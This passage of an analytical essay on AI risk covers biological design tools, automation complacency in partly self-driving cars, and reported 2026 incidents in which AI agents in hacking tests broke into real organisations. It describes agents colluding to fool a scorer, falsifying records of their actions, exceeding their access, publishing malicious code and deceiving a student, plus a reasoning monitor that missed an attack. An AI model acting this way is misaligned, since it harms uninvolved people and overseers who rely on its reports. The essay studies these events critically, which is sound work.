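Similar software now exists for biology. Biological design tools are AI models trained on biological data, such as protein structures or DNA sequences, that propose new proteins, stretches of DNA or whole genomes. Bengio and colleagues cite a study that rated 23% of the highest-performing tools as having high potential for misuse. Of these high-risk tools, 61.5% were fully open source. Another study they cite found that only 3% of 375 biological AI tools had any safeguards. By contrast, the makers of the large chatbots have added filters to their recent models because they could not rule out that the models would help a novice build a weapon.

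Researchers used such a model to design the complete genome of a working virus, a result that Bengio and colleagues call the first of its kind. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* (2026) reports that 16 of the designs became viruses that infected and killed bacteria. These viruses do not infect people, and the researchers had to build and test the designs to find out which worked.

Laboratory work is still the main limit, according to assessments from 2025 and 2026. The US National Academies concluded in 2025 that AI helps most with ideas and design, while testing designs experimentally is still a major bottleneck. Luhachack, Connell and Berger (2026), in *From capability uplift to capability governance*, accept this and add that the ability to model whole genomes does not mean AI can now design dangerous new pathogens. Kaelber (2026), in *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, thinks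 the tools already beat experts at some design tasks and help moderately skilled people, but can't invent a virus from nothing or remove the need for supplies.

Lentzos, who helped to write up the 2022 case, holds a similar view. According to enikos.gr's *MI5* (2026), a Greek account of a Guardian analysis, she is most worried about states and organisations that already have trained scientists and secure laboratories, because AI strengthens their expertise without replacing it. The article also describes five cases, which Anthropic disclosed in September 2026, of scientists who had tried to use its chatbot, Claude, for work that may have involved dangerous viruses or toxins. These cases suggest that experts find general models worth using, but they can't show who the typical misuser is, because a company sees only its own users and detects only some misuse.

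### Do general models lower the skill required?

Biological design tools have probably helped mainly experts so far. *Improving governance in the age of synthetic biology, artificial intelligence* (2026) distinguishes these tools, which raise what capable people can do, from language models, which mainly make existing knowledge easier to use. A language model could increase the number of people able to attempt an attack, and a design tool could increase the damage that the most capable of them could do.

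The evidence on the first point depends on whether the work is done on a computer or in a laboratory. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, compared novices who had language models with novices who had only the internet on eight sets of computer-based tasks. The novices with models were about four times as accurate. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices were not getting the most out of them.

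In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience eight weeks in the summer of 2025 to complete a series of laboratory tasks that together modelled the production of a virus. They randomly assigned about half to use language models without the usual safety filters as well as the internet, and the rest to use the internet alone. Four of the 77 people with models completed the core tasks (5.2%), as did 5 of the 76 without (6.6%).

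With so few successes, the trial could not have detected even a fairly large effect. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models might have cut success by three quarters or more than doubled it. Other measures slightly favoured the models. People with models got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked, and in a combined analysis they were an estimated 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, though that estimate is also compatible with no benefit. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource.

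Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went through the participants' conversations with the models and found that wrong advice had contributed to the result. The models had often made mistakes on a step that needed no laboratory skill, and some participants went into the laboratory with a plan that could not work. Models of 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes, so a trial with current models might find a larger effect, although the old data can't show how large. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, warn security planners against relying on attackers' inexperience, although many people read the result as proof that hands-on skill, which nobody can get from a text, protects the public.

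The line between specialised and general tools is also fading. Bengio and colleagues report that developers are adding chat interfaces to design software, and that general-purpose agents can now operate specialised tools for their users. Luhachack and colleagues think such combinations may matter more than any single model. An agent that can only discuss biology needs ordinary rules for responsible use, but one that can also order materials or control laboratory robots may need formal controls. In such a combination, the narrow tool supplies the dangerous knowledge, and the general model operates the tool so that the user doesn't have to learn how.

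### When the danger begins

Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, said in October 2026 that AI's potential to change the stakes on biological weapons was the misuse that worried him most, and that it was "not yet realised", according to LBC's *AI could give terrorists access to bioweapons if guardrails fail*. That is good news, but weak evidence about the hazard rate. If the rate of a serious attack with an AI-designed agent had been 10% a year since the 2022 paper, the chance of seeing none in five years would be exp(−0.5), or about 61%, so five years without an attack rules out only a very high rate.

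The case shows that a narrow system could already propose poisons in 2021, when no system came close to AGI, and that this required neither a large computer nor a large company. If misuse of such tools makes the coming years hazardous, the hazardous period has begun or will begin before AGI, and AGI will not have caused it. General-purpose models may increase the danger by helping people who lack the skill to use the tools directly. They can do that without matching people at everything, so this increase could also come before AGI.

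AGI would not end the danger either, since nobody can withdraw the design tools already public. Governments have started to pay for defences. Hindustan Times reports that Britain has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money to speed up work on vaccines and medicines and to keep AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon.

A forecast date for AGI is therefore a poor guide to when to act. Sarma and colleagues recommend basing safety measures on what AI can actually do and whether it weakens existing safeguards. In biology, Luhachack and colleagues suggest watching for signs such as an agent that can turn a broad goal into a sequence of computer and laboratory work by itself. Once an agent can do that, they would have evaluators check whether it can order materials or control instruments, and have a person approve each such action in advance.

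## Self-driving cars: whether a half-capable system is the most dangerous kind

Requiring a person to approve each of an AI agent's actions protects nobody if the person approves them without looking, as many people would after several hundred harmless ones. A system that fails every day may therefore be safer to supervise than one that fails once a year. If so, the most dangerous systems could be the half-capable ones, which work well enough that people stop paying attention but not well enough to run unsupervised. Cars are a good test of this idea because many people already supervise cars that partly drive themselves, while other cars drive with nobody at the wheel.

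### Why people stop watching

*Ironies of Automation*, by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), described the problem in industrial plants and aircraft cockpits. Engineers automate whatever they can and leave the operator the rest, which often means watching the machine and taking over when it goes wrong. Even a highly motivated person can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Skills also fade without practice, yet the operator has to take over just when something unusual has happened and the job needs more skill than normal. Operators who ran a plant by hand would arrive up to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing, but someone who takes over in an emergency has no time for that.

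Forcing people to pay attention doesn't work well either. Managers made operators keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Making the computer fail more often to keep operators alert would teach them to distrust it. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need help, may need the greatest spending on operator training.

Arbital's *Valley of Dangerous Complacency*, an entry in an online reference work, goes further and claims that improving a system can make it more dangerous. The mathematician John D. Cook makes the same claim in *The valley of medium reliability*. One of his examples is satellite navigation, which was harmless while nobody trusted it, became dangerous when people trusted it too much, and has since become good enough to be less dangerous again. Another is flooding. People in a flood plain buy flood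 insurance and people on a mountain top don't need it, so those most at risk live in between, where a flood is possible but hasn't happened yet.

Arbital's example is a robotic car. If it makes the right decision 99% of the time, its driver has to grab the wheel every day, and so stays alert and in practice. At 99.99%, the driver has to step in on only one day in 100, relaxes, gets rusty and eventually crashes. At 100%, the driver can relax safely. The sum behind this is

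crashes per day = rescues needed per day × share of rescues the driver misses.

This calculation resembles the earlier one for uncaught errors, except that the share of errors missed now depends on how often the system fails. The shares in the table are invented.

| The car needs rescuing | The driver misses | Crashes |
|---|---|---|
| once a day | 1 rescue in 10,000 | one in 27 years |
| once in 100 days | 1 rescue in 10 | one in 2.7 years |
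| once in 100 years | every rescue | one in 100 years |
| never | – | none |

Between the top two rows, the car becomes 100 times more reliable, but the driver becomes 1,000 times more likely to miss a rescue, so crashes become ten times more frequent. If the driver of the better car missed only one rescue in 200, the better car would be safer. So the claim needs evidence that people's attention falls faster than the system improves, not just that they watch good systems less carefully. The third row shows that the danger can end well before the car is perfect. Once a car needs rescuing less than once in 27 years, a driver who sleeps through every journey is safer than the alert driver in the top row.

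### A death in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car, a modified Volvo, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car's software detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. Uber had designed the software not to apply emergency braking if it could no longer prevent a crash. It had also switched off Volvo's own automatic braking, which might have interfered with Uber's radar. Only the operator in the driver's seat was left to prevent the crash.

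Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She spent nearly a third of the trip looking down towards it and looked up about one second before the impact. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash.

The operator had completed the same route 73 times with the car driving itself. The NTSB called her long distraction a typical effect of "automation complacency" and cited research showing that people are worse at detecting a system's failures when failures are rare. In *Death By Uber 4*, the human-factors specialist Marc Green argues that so many routine runs made her loss of vigilance inevitable, so the NTSB was wrong to name her as the probable cause and Uber as only a contributor. He dislikes the word "complacency" because it places the fault in the operator's mind.

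Green is right about the long-run effect of dull work, though choosing to stream a show is different from drifting off. But the operator who streamed the show was not the only one to break Uber's rule against phones. Uber caught 18 operators doing so between April 2017 and February 2018, although it seldom checked the videos from inside the cars.

However, the crash is a poor example of a nearly perfect system. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reports that Uber's test cars had 37 other crashes and incidents in the preceding 18 months, and that one operator had to take over to avoid a head-on collision. With about 40 cars in Tempe, an individual operator might still have gone months without seeing an incident. The crash does show that people can stop watching a system that everyone knows is unfinished.

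In autumn 2017 Uber had also cut the number of people in each car from two to one so that it could run more cars. After the crash it made several changes that did not require a more reliable driving system. It brought back the second person, left the Volvo's automatic braking on, and fitted cameras that alert both the operator and a supervisor when the operator looks away for several seconds.

### Tesla's Autopilot

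Tesla's Autopilot steers within a lane and keeps its distance from the vehicle ahead, but the driver has to watch the road the whole time. This is Level 2 on the industry's scale, which runs up to Level 5 for a car that can drive itself anywhere. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, closed a long investigation of Autopilot with *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024). NHTSA had reviewed 956 reported crashes and set aside 489 because there was too little data, another driver was at fault, Autopilot was off or the crash was irrelevant for some other reason.

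Of the remaining 467 crashes, 145 were skids on slippery roads. In another 111, the driver seems to have switched off the steering by accident. In the other 211, the front of the Tesla hit something in its path even though an attentive driver would have had time to avoid the collision or soften it. Those 211 crashes killed 14 people.

*Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), a companion document, covers 109 frontal crashes for which NHTSA could work out how long an attentive driver would have been able to see the hazard. The hazard would have been visible for at least five seconds in 59 of these crashes, and for at least ten seconds in 19 of those 59. NHTSA could trace the driver's reaction in 135 crashes, and in 82% of them the driver did not brake or braked less than a second before the impact. NHTSA blamed a mismatch between weak checks on the driver's attention and a system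 that encouraged drivers to trust it. Tesla was the outlier among the makers it compared.

This is strong evidence that inattentive drivers caused many avoidable crashes, but it doesn't show that people crash more often with Autopilot than without it. The sample contains only crashes, so it leaves out every journey in which a driver took over in time, and drivers of ordinary cars look at their phones too. NHTSA also couldn't work out a reliable crash rate, because Tesla mostly receives data on crashes that set off airbags or similar devices, and only 18% of police-recorded crashes involve airbags.

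Tesla claims that its more capable system, Full Self-Driving, makes driving much safer, and its finance chief has reportedly put the improvement at a factor of ten. Full Self-Driving obeys traffic signals and changes lanes, but it still needs an attentive driver. In a letter that the Office of Senator Markey (2026) published, Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal list problems with Tesla's figures:

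- Tesla compared its own airbag crashes with other vehicles' tow-away crashes, which include many milder ones.
- It compared fairly new Teslas with the whole US fleet, which is much older and has fewer safety features.
- It counted a crash only if the system was on within five seconds of the impact, while NHTSA's reporting rule uses 30 seconds.
- It can lose the data when a crash destroys the car's transmitter.

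All four would make the system look safer than it is, but that doesn't prove it is more dangerous than an unassisted driver. NHTSA doesn't require companies to report how far their cars travel, so outsiders can't determine whether it is.

Better warnings have not solved the attention problem. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars to strengthen Autopilot's checks on drivers. PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024) reports at least 20 crashes involving cars that had received the fix. NHTSA's testers found no difference between the old and new warnings when they covered the cabin camera.

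In September 2026 a congressman asked for action over 43 videos that appear to show people asleep in moving Teslas, 17 of them from that year, according to CNA's *House Democrat urges US action over sleeping Tesla drivers*. A count of videos can rise just because more people own the system or film one another. But the Russian news report *43 водителя Tesla засняли спящими за рулём с включенным автопилотом* (2026) describes a Californian owner who admitted sleeping with Full Self-Driving on and said it was because the system had got better. The following month a Tesla drove through a closed section of motorway in Fairfield, California, and seriously injured two police officers in a parked patrol car. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with the system on, though Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) notes that investigators have not confirmed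 that it was on.

### Cars with nobody at the wheel

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, runs driverless taxis in several American cities. These are Level 4 cars, which need no human supervision but work only under certain conditions. The best independent comparison with human drivers is *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers. It reports that the cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, and 81% fewer crashes with injuries, over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024.

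Crash rates for driverless cars and human drivers are hard to compare because companies have to report even minor bumps by driverless cars, while human drivers leave about half of all crashes unreported. IIHS researchers reviewed each report and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police, which left 64 for Waymo's driverless cars. Applying this standard takes judgment, and a stricter or looser one would change the result. Waymo's crash rate in Phoenix was 76% lower than the human rate, but it was only 35% lower in San Francisco and was 4% higher in Austin, where Waymo had driven relatively little.

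Waymo's own figures are more recent and more flattering. Over 271 million driverless miles up to June 2026, it reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries. To make the comparison fair, it leaves motorways out of the human figures, gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and raises the human injury rate to allow for unreported crashes. It doesn't make that last adjustment for serious injuries, so it may understate its advantage there. But the 95% reduction is based on about three crashes where 58 would be expected, and deaths are rarer still, so the data are still too sparse to compare death rates precisely.

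*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), an earlier version of the analysis that Waymo's researchers published in a peer-reviewed journal, covers 56.7 million miles. According to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*, the study found 85% fewer serious injuries and 96% fewer crashes at junctions. IIHS's independent result makes Waymo's findings hard to dismiss as marketing. But the human drivers in these comparisons include drunk and drowsy people, in cars of every age, so a sober, rested person in a new car would be harder to beat.

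Ordinary cars, Teslas and Waymo's taxis differ in their sensors, roads and drivers as well as in their reliability, so they shouldn't be treated as points on one curve with Teslas in the dip. A proper test would follow one system as it improved, with the same kind of drivers on the same roads. Of the 89 Waymo crashes that IIHS judged serious enough to report, 25 happened while a person was supervising, but the published mileage covers only driverless operation, so we can't compare crash rates with and without supervision.

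There is good evidence that people supervise capable systems badly, and fairly good evidence that a very capable system doesn't need supervision. Nobody has shown that the stage in between is more dangerous than what came before it. If it is, it need not be a period in history that ends when driverless cars arrive. Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in 2020, and people were still falling asleep in supervised Teslas six years later. The danger lasts as long as companies sell systems that need watching to people who won't watch them, and a company can avoid it by waiting until its cars no longer need a driver.

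### From cars to general AI

*AI and the ironies of automation* applies Bainbridge's paper to office work, where AI agents increasingly do the job while a person is supposed to step in if something goes wrong. Bainbridge worried that automated plants relied on the skills of operators who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills. Similarly, a law firm that gives all its drafting to AI may have nobody in twenty years who can tell a good contract from a bad one. Cook adds that AI's failures become stranger as they become rarer, so experience of human mistakes is a poor guide to them. Bainbridge also wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, but a language model can give a wrong answer with complete confidence.

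Supervising an agent can be harder than supervising a car. A Tesla driver who looks up will usually see the lorry, but someone who reads an agent's code or financial plan with full attention may still not see what is wrong with it. Bainbridge also recognised that if a computer makes the decisions because human judgment isn't good enough, the human has no good way of deciding which of them to accept. Cameras that track a supervisor's eyes would not solve this problem.

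The comparison also fails because a car has one task, which millions of miles of driving can test, while a general system has thousands and is better at some than others. Someone who has found it reliable at summarising reports may trust it to move money, a task on which it has no record. People would have to get through the dangerous stage again for each kind of work.

A car crash also harms the people nearby and then ends. One car's mistake doesn't make the next car crash, though cars that run the same software can share a fault. In November 2026, according to CBT News, NHTSA was looking into 2,895 Waymo cars over school bus violations, most of which happened after a software update meant to prevent them. But engineers can find and fix such faults while the damage is still limited. An agent's mistake can spread through the files, accounts and other agents that rely on its work. The agents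 that broke into companies' computers in 2026 harmed organisations that had never agreed to use them.

The most important difference concerns the bottom row of the table. A car that never needs a human to take over is safe because it has no aims of its own, so improving its driving only makes it better at getting passengers where they want to go. A general system might become better at everything while pursuing something its users don't want. It could then work for years without anyone noticing an error, and its supervisors would have stopped watching long before it did any harm.

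## The 2026 break-ins by AI agents

In January 2026 an AI model that Anthropic was testing broke into other organisations' computers. Anthropic did not find out until August, by which time it had disclosed three similar incidents. OpenAI's agents had also spent several days attacking another company, and an agent in a British government test had tried to trick a stranger into accepting malicious code.

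Every break-in happened during a test of how well AI can hack. The usual test is a capture-the-flag exercise, in which an agent must break into a practice machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text, called the flag. Testers switch off the filters that normally stop a model from helping with attacks, to see what it can do without them.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In early July 2026 OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a collection of such exercises. Each agent had to capture its flag through one specified weakness in a program, and the instructions warned that any other route would count as a failure. ExploitGym's makers estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs can't be broken into through the specified weakness, so many agents had an impossible task.

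OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found they could leave messages for one another in a shared system for installing software. OpenAI later let two researchers from the evaluation group METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI-safety organisation, examine the records. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days.

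Within hours the agents worked out how to produce the right flag for any task without breaking into anything. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed the automated scorer would check how each agent had obtained its flag, so they organised research projects on fooling the scorer. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments. Others gave up their chance of passing to run risky experiments for the group, sometimes because an agent acting as a recruiter had pressed them to.

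On 10 July an agent found working login details exposed on the internet for Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents were looking for records of other ExploitGym runs stored there that might show how the scorer worked. About 700 joined the attack, and they gained control of some of the company's servers before it cut them off on 13 July. They never found a general way to fool the scorer, but they hadn't needed one. OpenAI had not set up the scorer to check how agents got their flags, so the cheat from the first day would have worked.

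OpenAI acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the agents compromised parts of its research systems as well as Hugging Face's. Thubron's *Anthropic AI went rogue during a cyber test* reports that accounts on four other online services were also compromised.

According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents recognised that the attack was unethical and unrelated to their assigned tasks. They joined because they thought it would help the group cheat, and because they tended to help their peers. Of the 533 agents already using the message board when the attack began, more than 90% took part. At least a fifth of the agents showed a clear interest in falsifying the record of their own actions, and about 7% managed it in small trials. In their written reasoning, they named the scorer, not the people at OpenAI, as the one to deceive.

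The report's counts are more reliable than its account of motives. OpenAI set the dates that the investigation covered and could remove confidential information from the report, though it and the investigators agreed on the questions. The three investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises and more than a thousand very long transcripts to review, so they left most of the reading to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. About 5% of the attacking agents had run the same model, and nearly all the rest had run an unreleased research model. The investigators could not rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had misled them.

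### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its own tests. On 30 July it reported that it had reviewed 141,006 runs and found three break-ins. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found the January case again but nothing else as serious. One outside firm had built all the exercises involved. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given them access. The instructions did not say which systems were off limits.

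Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for its fictional target, which had a similar name. It attacked the company in four runs, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. An unreleased research model broke into the accounts of unrelated organisations and stopped when it concluded that they were real. In the January case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after trying and failing to abandon its task.

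Claude Mythos 5 took the most worrying actions. It published a malicious package in the public library from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database.

In July, Anthropic treated these cases as close to operational failures, because the models had kept writing that the internet they saw was simulated. In September, it withdrew that judgement and admitted that it should not have relied on Claude's stated beliefs. It now found two kinds of misalignment: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness, a willingness to risk harm for the sake of a task.

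One experiment supports the charge of bias particularly well. Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the evidence that the model had seen during the attack, one piece at a time and without the preceding work. The fresh copies were much more likely to recognise it as a sign of a real system. So Mythos 5 could interpret the evidence, but did so less well in the middle of a task that it would have had to give up if the system was real.

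Some of Anthropic's findings make the break-ins less alarming. It found that each agent worked alone, that none tried to hide what it had done, and that none pursued any goal beyond the exercise it had been given.

### The British test of Mythos 5

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models for the British government. In July it ran hacking exercises on two simulated networks, 122 times in all, with seven models. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI deliberately gave the agents open internet access, so none of them had to escape the test environment to get online. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

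In the worst run, Mythos 5 failed to get into the simulated network and wrongly concluded that it could get in through a small project on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. It submitted malicious code to the project, created fake accounts to vouch for the code, and emailed malware to the maintainer. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* reports that Sinan Can Demir, a student in Texas, warned the maintainer. The agent then argued with Demir under two names until he began to doubt his finding. He ran the code in isolation, checked it with Claude's help and confirmed that it was malicious, and the maintainer rejected the code.

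AISI noticed odd data traffic on 28 July, three days after the incident began, and stopped the tests within about an hour. It found no real-world harm. But Thubron reports that AISI had never before seen "deception of this severity" aimed, unprompted, at a real person. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) summarises Anthropic's own review, which also found severe overreach and dishonesty.

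AISI's researchers then replayed the attack to find out whether the model had been confused. During a long task, a model periodically replaces its record of the work with a shorter summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the code and added up to 16 clarifications, such as that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*). They then let the model continue while another program simulated the outside world's responses, so that nobody could be hurt.

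The clarifications did not change the rate of attack. With all 16 in place, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs. Yet with about four clarifications, when the researchers asked it directly, it answered more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. It usually stopped only when they also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", and it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate of ignoring the ban could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%.

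### Did the agents misjudge where they were?

On one reading, these were quasi-intelligent systems that had learned to solve hacking puzzles and mistook the real world for another puzzle because they did not properly grasp the difference. According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), when AISI first reported its incident, it was not yet sure at what point the agent had understood that it was acting in the real world.

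Opus 4.7 fits this reading fairly well. It recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise and hardly ever questioned this. When Anthropic replayed parts of the run with hints that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

The other reading is that capable systems were pursuing a goal regardless of where they were. The Hugging Face attack is the best evidence for this, since the agents knew they were outside their task. They were wrong about the scorer, but they did not mistake Hugging Face for a test environment.

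Mythos 5 kept saying that its targets were simulated, which seems at first to support both readings, but its mistakes all favored that conclusion. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of bad argument that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real. In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 argued that the project's owner was probably a bot because the project contained a file for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers use such assistants. In 12%, it treated the date, 2026, as a sign that the world was fake. The researchers found no comparably bad argument that the maintainer was real.

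One-sided errors don't have to come from a goal. A model in a hacking exercise can sensibly start by guessing that the exercise is simulated, and it might just be slow to give up that guess. However, less capable Claude models started from the same guess and gave fewer bad arguments, so lack of ability doesn't explain the difference. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training had rewarded reasoning that let a model finish its task, even if the reasoning was unsound. They couldn't check this because they had no access to Anthropic's training records. Anthropic reviewed its own training and found no single cause.

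"Regardless" is still too strong. An explicit ban stopped Mythos 5 in 22 of 25 runs. In Anthropic's replays of the malicious-package incident, unambiguous evidence that the internet was real also stopped it, though weaker evidence did not. The research model stopped on its own, but it kept attacking in most of the replays, so its restraint may have been luck.

The second reading fits Mythos 5 and the Hugging Face agents better, though the goal was narrow and orders could often override it. The goal was partly responsible for the misjudgement. This also weakens the reassurance that Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus drew from models' lack of persistent goals. The Hugging Face agents did not choose their original goal, but they pursued it for days by means that nobody had suggested.

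### What each reading predicts for stronger models

If the agents were confused about their surroundings, stronger models should do better, because judging one's surroundings is a skill. Break-ins would then be a problem of partly capable AI, like drivers falling asleep in cars that nearly drive themselves, and the danger would fade as AI became more general.

If the agents were pursuing a goal, greater ability would increase the danger, because a stronger model finds more ways around whatever is stopping it. The danger would fall only if developers changed what models are willing to do or prevented them from doing it, not simply because AGI had arrived.

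AISI tested eight models on 100 simulated scenarios in which an agent on a hacking exercise could attack an outsider. OpenAI's stronger models did so more often. GPT-5.5 never delivered malicious code to an outsider, GPT-5.6 Sol did in 7% of runs, and GPT-6 Astra did in 32%. Among Anthropic's models, the rate rose from 8% for Opus 4.8 to 60% for Mythos 5, then fell to 1% or less for three later models. Anthropic also found a fall in its replica of one of the incidents, where Mythos 5 was willing to do something severely harmful about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports rates from a replay of the GitHub attack of 83% for Mythos 5 and between 0% and 13% for three other models.

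Confusion doesn't explain why OpenAI's models got worse with each version, and the pursuit of goals doesn't by itself explain why Anthropic's improved.

The models' reasons for not attacking are more informative than the attack rates. When the newer models in AISI's scenarios did not attack, they mostly wrote that an attack would be harmful or outside the task. Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly wrote that it was impractical, for instance because they could not create the account they needed. A more capable model that reasoned the same way would get past more of these obstacles. So GPT-5.5 may have a perfect record only because it wasn't good enough at hacking to attack.

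The improvement in the newer Claude models might also not be real. They wrote that their behavior might be being tested more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of runs, and models that suspect a test generally don't attack. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore couldn't tell how much of the improvement came from better alignment and how much from better detection of tests.

A different suspicion distorts the results the other way. GPT-6 Astra usually didn't ask whether it was on trial, but in 89% of runs it stated that the responses to its commands were fabricated, as they were. It may therefore have attacked more freely than it would in the real world, and 32% may be too high. Either way, testing becomes less informative as models get better at recognising tests, which is a problem on both readings. (Researchers have also tried to measure directly whether stronger models fail at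 random or consistently in one direction.)

### Amodei's inference

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, sees the Hugging Face attack as a warning of something much larger. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) calls the agents a "fanatically devoted collective". Writing in September 2026, he worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar group could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He therefore calls for slower development of AI.

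The argument needs these premises:

1. In July, agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack, because it served their goal.
2. AI is improving so fast that a similar group could seize much of the internet within a year.
3. The agents of that time will be about as misaligned as those of July.
4. They will get the chance, because nothing effective will be in their way.
5. Their goal will lead them to do something that damaging.

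METR's investigation strongly supports the first premise. Amodei bases the second on the speed of progress since the summer, which he attributes mainly to AI's growing ability to build its successors. The autumn's results in mathematics make very fast progress easier to believe, but the agents would have to improve a great deal. In July hundreds of them worked for days and failed to fool one scorer, and they sometimes came into conflict with one another. Anyone trying to take over the internet would also face defenders with their own AI. A year may be enough, but although Amodei is well placed to make this estimate, it is still a guess.

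The fifth premise is more plausible than it first seems, because extra computers and passwords help with almost any goal, even if an agent that wants a good test score has little use for the whole internet. Hugging Face had nothing to do with the agents' tasks, but they attacked it because they thought it might hold useful information. A more capable group of agents could do far more damage for an equally minor reason.

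Critics have mostly attacked the fourth premise. The security specialist Ross McKerchar, in *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, described the Hugging Face attack as "more of a containment story than an attacker story" and drew the same lesson from Anthropic's incidents. The programmer Simon Willison found the British incident "entirely unsurprising", because AISI had left internet access open and switched off the filters. Anthropic calculates that the filters on one of its released models would have blocked its three main incidents, and Wijk and colleagues think such filters would probably have stopped many steps in the Hugging Face attack.

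This is a good reply to anyone who expects the same behaviour from a chatbot on sale to the public, but a weaker one to Amodei, because the most capable models exist first inside the companies that build them, where testers have reason to run them without filters. All the break-ins began there. OpenAI was also trying to contain its agents, and failed. Some safeguards also work better than others against a model that deceives itself. Anthropic tested a monitor that reads a model's reasoning after the event, and it missed the malicious-package incident because it accepted Mythos 5's arguments that the target was simulated. Monitors that block actions as they happen caught this behaviour.

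Another objection is that the damage was small. Amodei concedes that nobody was hurt and the economic cost was minimal. This counts against the view that the agents of July were already a catastrophic danger, but he says only that stronger ones would be. Luck also helped limit the damage. Mythos 5's code stayed out of the GitHub project because a student happened to examine it and did not give in.

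The best objection is to the third premise, because developers did respond. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research model. Anthropic added tests for such misconduct and set stricter conditions for outside testers. AISI began checking that its exercises can be solved by the intended route, which should remove one incentive to cheat. If the newer Claude models really are better behaved, then Amodei's assumption of a "similar level of misalignment" already no longer holds for at least one developer's models.

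But a lower rate of misconduct doesn't guarantee less harm. If Mythos 5 attempts an attack in 80% of some set of situations and succeeds in a tenth of its attempts, it carries out a successful attack in 8% of the situations. A successor that attempts an attack in only 30% of them but succeeds in 40% of its attempts would do so in 12%. These success rates are invented, but the better-behaved model would do more damage whenever its success rate rose by a larger factor than its attempt rate fell.

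The responses also came late. Wijk and colleagues note that, by OpenAI's account, its agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, two months before the attack, and went on compromising its systems after Hugging Face had shut them out. Anthropic's checks before releasing Mythos 5 gave no warning of misalignment this severe. Developers can repair a fault after it appears in an incident that does little harm, as they did in 2026. Amodei's argument is strongest for a fault that first appears in a model able to do great harm.

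## Two experiments on how stronger models go wrong

A fault in a very capable model could make it blunder or make it steadily pursue a goal nobody intended. Greater ability should make blunders rarer but the pursuit of an unintended goal more dangerous. The 2026 break-ins show signs of both. That year, two research teams published measurements that help to tell the two kinds of failure apart.

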